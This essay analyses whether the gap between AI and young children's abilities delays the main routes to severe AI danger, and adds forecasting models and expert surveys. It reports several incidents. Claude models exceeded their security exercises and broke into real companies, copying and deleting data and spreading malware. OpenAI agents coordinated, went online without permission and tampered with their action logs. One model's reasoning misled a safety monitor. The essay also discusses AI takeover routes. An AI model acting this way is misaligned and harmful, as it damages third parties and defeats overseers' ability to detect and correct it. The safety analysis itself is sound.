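Four possible routes to severe danger from AI are computer intrusion, help with weapons, a feedback loop in AI research, and an AI system taking power in the physical world and keeping it without human help. Only the last depends heavily on abilities that children have and AI lacks. The other three could happen while robots still struggle to tidy a kitchen.

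Abilities that both children and AI lack, such as judging whether a research result matters, fall outside the gap.

| Danger | Abilities it needs | Which of them lie inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Understanding code, finding weaknesses, persisting for hours | None |
| Helping people make weapons | Expert knowledge, finding out why an attempt failed, laboratory handwork | The handwork, which the person supplies |
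| A feedback loop in AI research | Coding, running experiments, judging results | None |
| Taking and holding power | Planning, persuasion, intrusion, handling money, running mines, power stations and chip factories | The physical work and some of the skill of dealing with people face to face |

### Breaking into computers

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four intrusions by its own models. Each began as a security exercise in which a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

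In runs of 10 to 34 hours, the models got into real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found that the models were pursuing only their assigned task and had not tried to hide what they did.

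A case at OpenAI was worse in both respects. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had given about 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

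None of these incidents came close to mass loss of life. But intrusion can do physical damage without a robot. In December 2015, human hackers cut off the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with computer attacks, because AI can speed up both. AI can therefore do serious harm through intrusion without a child's abilities, but it is less clear that intrusion alone could cause a catastrophe.

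### When poor judgement adds to the danger

The models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet. In July, Anthropic accepted their stated belief that everything was a simulation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By September, it had concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

Two experiments on Mythos 5 support this. In one, researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. In the other, the researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking about as much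 as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This looks like a failure of ordinary judgement. A six-year-old playing burglars usually knows that the neighbours' house is not part of the game. Mythos 5 could often tell a simulation from reality when it had no task to finish, so it did not simply lack the concept. Adults also rationalise under pressure to meet a target, but competence requires sound judgement across situations, and the model's judgement failed in one where it mattered.

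This kind of gap makes AI more dangerous. The model did damage because it was expert at breaking into computers but had unreliable judgement. It would have done no damage without that skill, and it would have stopped if its judgement had been better.

The problem also occurred outside those exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

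Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to catch dangerous behaviour. When researchers tested the monitor on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about half once they removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

Anthropic found no single cause, but training probably contributed. Many training tasks use simulated websites, where a model is right to assume it is in a simulation. Anthropic had also left out some impossible exercises in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Early evidence had suggested that these exercises made models lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

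Newer models did better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only when they correctly said that the setting was fake, so their rates in real situations could be quite different. But the improvement suggests that developers can reduce this part of the gap through training, without first giving AI a child's dexterity or vision.

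### Helping people make weapons

A model that advises a weapon-maker doesn't need physical skills, because the person can do the physical work. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo without causing any known illness, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had money, equipment and willing workers, but made basic scientific mistakes. Language models are good at supplying expert knowledge.

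A beginner can follow correct instructions and still fail for lack of practice, which limits what advice can do. This protects people to some extent, but because the limit is on human skill, it would remain even if robots became as dexterous as children. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat from automated research and from misalignment (AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend).

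The gap in physical abilities could even make biological weapons more dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus then copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Better robots could help with much of that work, but without them AI may speed up the threat more than the response.

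The danger depends on how much a model adds to what a determined person could learn elsewhere, and on how well developers prevent misuse. Comparing AI with children doesn't help estimate either.

### The feedback loop in AI research

According to premise 3, automated AI research could lead to severe danger. The argument for calm on this point relies on premise 2, that such research will be automated late.

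Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, explain that whether the loop speeds up depends on the balance between two effects. If AI does all the research, each advance lets the same chips support a larger or more capable AI workforce, but further advances become harder to find. Researchers summarise this balance with a number, r, which can be read as how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

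Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has grown by a factor of 2^r. The time needed for a doubling therefore changes each round by a factor of

2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r).

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.5, each takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows.

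Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data, and scarce chips, slow training runs or tasks that are hard to automate could still limit progress.

The loop is also dangerous because people play a smaller and smaller part in it. Researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice faults and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system could then pass its faults on to its successors.

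For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that it would amplify all the other risks. Automating AI research matters for premise 3 because faster research could also produce the physical skills that AI still lacks.

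The 25 participants were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". People who write about a danger may be more worried by it than their colleagues are. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies, who see the newest systems but whose employers profit from high expectations. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

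The participants' doubts concerned chips, data and research ideas rather than abilities young children have, so they do little to support the original argument for calm. Many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out, and two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

### Taking power and keeping it

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that greater intelligence brings equally greater power. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he imagined putting a modern genius in a Neolithic village. The villagers could kill the genius, however intelligent and knowledgeable he was.

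In an earlier reply to Davis, Rob Bensinger imagined someone travelling a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they wanted, who could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power. Davis's example differs mainly in that the genius has no tools.

Like the genius, an AI system depends on others for electricity, working chips and maintenance. But it would start in a world full of machines it can already operate, and it can be in many places at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Finding and shutting down many copies of a program is far harder for a government than overpowering one stranger is for villagers.

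Davis also thought it fairly easy to design a machine that people can turn off, except when the machine runs something people cannot do without, such as the power grid, or when someone has deliberately built it to resist being turned off. The first exception will matter more as organisations hand over more of their work to AI. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems might keep running on computers outside their developers' control.

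The gap matters most for whether AI could hold power without people. It would need robots to mine metals, mend power lines and replace broken equipment. Today's robots often fail at unfamiliar household chores, so they could not keep a chip factory running. If an AI system killed everyone today, it would soon lose its electricity supply. Premise 3 is therefore right about this danger, at least for now.

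An AI system could also rule through people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It could do much of this in writing, so clumsy timing in spoken conversation would hardly matter. A small group of people could use AI to rule in a similar way. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. The gap makes soldiers hard to replace, but it is much less of an obstacle to replacing analysts, censors and tax officials, who could otherwise refuse to help.

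Davis estimated a less than 1 in 100 chance that autonomous AI would become a major problem within 200 years. He was much more worried about people misusing AI. His timeline assumed that machines would take decades to acquire common sense, and he said startling progress in understanding would change it. For example, a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it would have impressed him, and language models now do this routinely.

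Davis also expected common sense to make AI safer, because a machine that had it would see no point in committing mass murder to fetch some milk. The Mythos 5 incident counts against this view. The model could recognise signs of a real system but still attacked one, so its ability to understand the situation did not ensure that it behaved sensibly. Davis's doubts about turning intelligence into power are stronger, because they do not depend on how fast AI improves.

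### Why METR judged the risk low

METR's assessment of Anthropic's models is a better reason for calm than the comparison with children. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well.

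This supports one part of the argument for calm, that a system can be safe because it is not yet able to do enough harm. But the limits that matter have little to do with what young children can do. Anthropic's own case begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These capabilities, which six-year-olds lack, would help the models act against their developers without being caught.

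METR's agreement was also cautious. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

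Such reassurance lasts only as long as the limits do, and evaluators have to establish it again for each new model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By late September, METR was testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so evaluators might not learn that a model has overcome a limit until developers are already using it.

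Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk but puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). These views are compatible if current models are safe mainly because of limits that later models may not have. His figure is a personal judgement, and experts differ widely. Davis gave a much milder outcome less than a tenth of that probability, over a period twenty times as long.

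## How the gap changes estimates of when danger arrives

The gap should delay estimates of when AI becomes dangerous only to the extent that the danger depends on abilities AI still lacks. People who think AI must match children's abilities before it can do serious harm can reasonably expect a longer wait, but for those who think narrower abilities are enough, the clumsiness of robots should barely delay the estimate.

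### A simple model

Let r be the probability that a given danger requires closing the gap (this has nothing to do with the r of the feedback loop). Let G be the chance that AI closes the gap by some chosen year, and N the chance that narrower abilities suffice by then. The chance that the danger is possible by that year is

rG + (1 − r)N.

Suppose G is 0.1 and N is 0.4.

| r | Through closing the gap, rG | Through narrower abilities, (1 − r)N | Total |
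|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But two people who agree about how fast AI is improving can still differ almost threefold in their estimates of the danger. The disagreement between people who are reassured by the gap and people who aren't is mostly about r.

People who disagree about r should also react differently to news. If a breakthrough in robot hands doubled G to 0.2, the estimate would rise from 0.13 to 0.22 for someone who puts r at 0.9, but only from 0.37 to 0.38 for someone who puts it at 0.1.

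The value of r depends on the danger. It is close to 0 for breaking into computers and close to 1 for an AI system holding power without any human help. The model gives only the chance that a danger is possible. Whether it happens depends on safeguards and on what people and AI systems try to do.

A small survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a disagreement of this kind. The participants were eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When both groups were told to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting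 a month, the medians were close, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what would follow. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probabilities were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Some difference remained even when they assumed a tripling of speed. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene. Eighteen participants are too few to settle anything, but these two groups seem to disagree less about AI research than about what it could do to the physical world.

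### If AI speeds up the research

G is fixed in the table, but AI that speeds up research could also help close the gap. Suppose closing it would take 20 more years of research at the present pace, and AI makes research 3.6 times faster, as in the earlier example where it does 80% of the work ten times faster. Closing the gap would then take about 5.6 years.

If that raised G from 0.1 to 0.3, the three totals in the table would become 0.31, 0.35 and 0.39. The argument about r would then hardly matter, because the two routes would be nearly equally likely to make the danger possible.

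This calculation fails if part of the research cannot be sped up. Suppose 8 of the 20 years are spent on physical experiments that take as long as before. The total is then 8 + 12/3.6, or about 11.3 years. Developing robot hands probably involves many such experiments. A company can collect recordings faster by buying more robots, but it is hard to learn in a week whether a mechanical finger will survive a year of use.

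Scarce chips would also slow AI progress. By Cotra's square-root rule, 3.6 times as much research with the same chips produces better methods only 1.9 times as fast, which shortens 20 years to 10.5. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out a sceptical view in which chips hold back AI, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories hold back automation, so the whole process could take decades. The reply is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. They have supplied about half of the growth in AI since 2020, so if they improved ten times as fast, AI would improve about five times as fast even with no new chips. This reply addresses the limit on chips but not the time it takes to build factories.

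Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that is good at everything else, because developers would still have to collect data in other fields. For example, a better training method cannot supply missing recordings of touch. It might reduce the number needed, though, since children can learn from a few years' worth of touch.

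### What the expert panel expects

The largest current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and, later, who was right.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. An AI system would count as AGI if it beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree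 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Those answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, after allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. The dates are also for when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the system exists.

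The definition excludes physical work, where the gap looks widest, so a system could meet it and still be unable to dress itself or pick up a cat. The forecast is therefore closer to an estimate of N than of G. It sets a higher bar than N requires, because AI would not need to match good lawyers and accountants to carry out intrusions or automate AI research.

The wording of LEAP's questions has led to a reporting error before. The blogger titotal found that one item asked what share of the 2030 panel would say that progress had been "rapid", but the institute's report treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the share and the probability can differ even for a perfect forecaster. Someone who is 60% sure of rapid progress, and sure that everyone will recognise it, expects an average share of 60%, but so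 does someone who expects the panel to split 60 to 40 whatever happens. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

LEAP's survey wave on AI research ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. But GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

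Something similar happened in the spring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

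### The AI Futures Project's distributions

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects much faster progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

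| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and much of the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates are about three years apart and Lifland's are about 43 years apart. Quoting only Lifland's median would leave out the one in ten chance he gives to this happening after October 2070.

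One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at these companies, and assume that u − 1 doubles every T months. The wait until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder is

T · log₂[(u_final − 1) / (u_now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present speed-up, 20 for the final one and 5 months for the doubling time, T. These values imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the date would move to about May 2029. If instead T were 10 months, it would move to early 2030. The result depends heavily on estimates that come partly from employees' impressions of their own productivity.

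In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the project's forecasters moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by then at under 4%. A surprise that large is a reason to distrust the narrower distributions, and the true date could be later than they suggest as well as earlier.

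Tadepalli thinks they overreacted. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had given its researchers more chips for experiments, as a company would naturally do if AI were making them more productive. When asked what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, contributed.

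### Which reasons concern child-like abilities

Few of the reasons given for the fast forecasts involve children or everyday skills. Lifland and colleagues base their forecasts on coding speed, revenue and computing power. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* model, the closest thing to the gap is a setting for whether AI still cannot do a long tail of coding tasks after it has mastered most of them. A missing human ability would matter in that model only if it made some of those tasks hard for AI.

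Forecasters who expect slower progress rely on the gap more often. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who said companies were paying experts to write huge numbers of questions and worked answers. Millidge took this as a sign that models still lacked the core of human learning, and moved slightly towards longer timelines. Patel added that the problem was easiest to see in robotics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The shortage of robot data persisted, so he evidently no longer thinks it will delay other AI progress.

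*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues that AGI must be able to see, and that models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text. An older forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, also raised data efficiency. It listed the need for new ways of learning by trial and error as an obstacle, and gave a 40% chance of overcoming it. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so a machine that learned like a person would have time to do so before 2043. The commenter assumed that developers would first find a way to make machines learn like people, which is the disputed part.

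All these are reasons to think G is low. They are reasons to expect danger late only if r is also high, and forecasters seldom argue separately that it is.

### How past forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted six months ahead typically took 6 to 18 months.

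The worst misses were in mathematics. Todd himself had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving one. LEAP's experts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

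Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. Most of the forecasters came through a newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were much more bullish about AI progress than the public.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
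| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were close on most of the tests, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to beginners.

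Not every forecast was too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

### Whether the errors carry over to the gap

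Forecasters who were wrong about AI's progress in mathematics will not necessarily be as wrong about when AI can tie shoelaces. Most of the scored forecasts concern tasks that a computer can present and mark, which models can easily practise. Where the gap between AI and young children involves such tasks, it has also closed abruptly, as on BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3. It would be reasonable to bring forward estimates for other abilities of this kind, such as recognising the use of an unfamiliar object in a picture.

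Cotra's predictions for 2026 have had more mixed results. In January she gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similar video game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts this as achieved by June, when Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. She gave the same chance to AI organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, food and cake. By August she could find no clear case of this, although every component seemed to be within reach, and AI was not close to planning a wedding.

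AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while its progress in organising events was only roughly on schedule. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Joining a family conversation as a four-year-old does, or handling an unfamiliar object as a six-year-old does, is hard to specify, so her record probably makes AI seem to be closing the gap faster than it is.

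In the 2025 forecasts, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but interpret them so differently that their dates for human-level AI are decades apart. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is therefore little help in judging which of them has the right r, or the right date for a dexterous robot.

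The errors therefore mainly justify a higher N. Increasing N from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the estimate from 0.37 to 0.55 for someone whose r is 0.1, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for someone whose r is 0.9.

### Hanson's case for waiting

If danger is far off, it may be better to prepare later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, the George Mason University economist argued that people will know more about the problem later, and that resources saved now can grow in the meantime. He imagined people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done nothing useful because they knew nothing about the systems involved.

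Hanson expected most problems with AI to appear first as small, concrete failures, much as problems with cars appear as crashes, and he thought engineers work best when they have a particular design to work on. He wanted perhaps 10 to 100 people to think about the risk in general, and a tracking system to show when everyone else should start. He also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that space colonisation is imminent, and the public may be slow to believe them when it is true.

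He was confident there was time because of something like this gap. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, because intelligence consists of many specialised tools and progress usually comes in small steps. AI researchers could not yet reproduce even the many small things insects do reliably in messy surroundings.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied two months later in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*. If human-level AI takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5, the safety work will finish five years too late even if it starts now, and waiting for a clear signal would add to the delay. Seeing a system misbehave does not show people how to fix it, and they might try one failed remedy after another while the accidents get worse. Starting early also gives safety work more influence, because it is far easier to steer away from a dangerous design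 decades before it works than after someone has published the code. There may also be little warning, just as nobody knew how close the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was to being proved until Grigori Perelman posted a proof in 2002.

Much of what Hanson wanted to see before the work started has now happened. Engineers can study particular systems that have broken into real companies, rerun the incidents and test remedies. His view that concrete faults are easier to work on has held up well, but for dangers with a low r it is now a reason to do the work. The worry about crying wolf also remains serious. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people who heard only the medians may dismiss the next warning.

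For dangers with a high r, such as AI that could run an economy of robots alone, waiting is easier to defend because no such robots exist to study. Hanson conceded that if AI could arrive all at once, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a 0.5% chance each year, which he called "pretty high". The model's estimate of 0.13, spread evenly over ten years, is 1.3% a year. Waiting would be safe if progress were slow and gave plenty of warning, as Hanson expects, but if faster research can shorten 20 years to 5.6, there may be too little warning to prepare.
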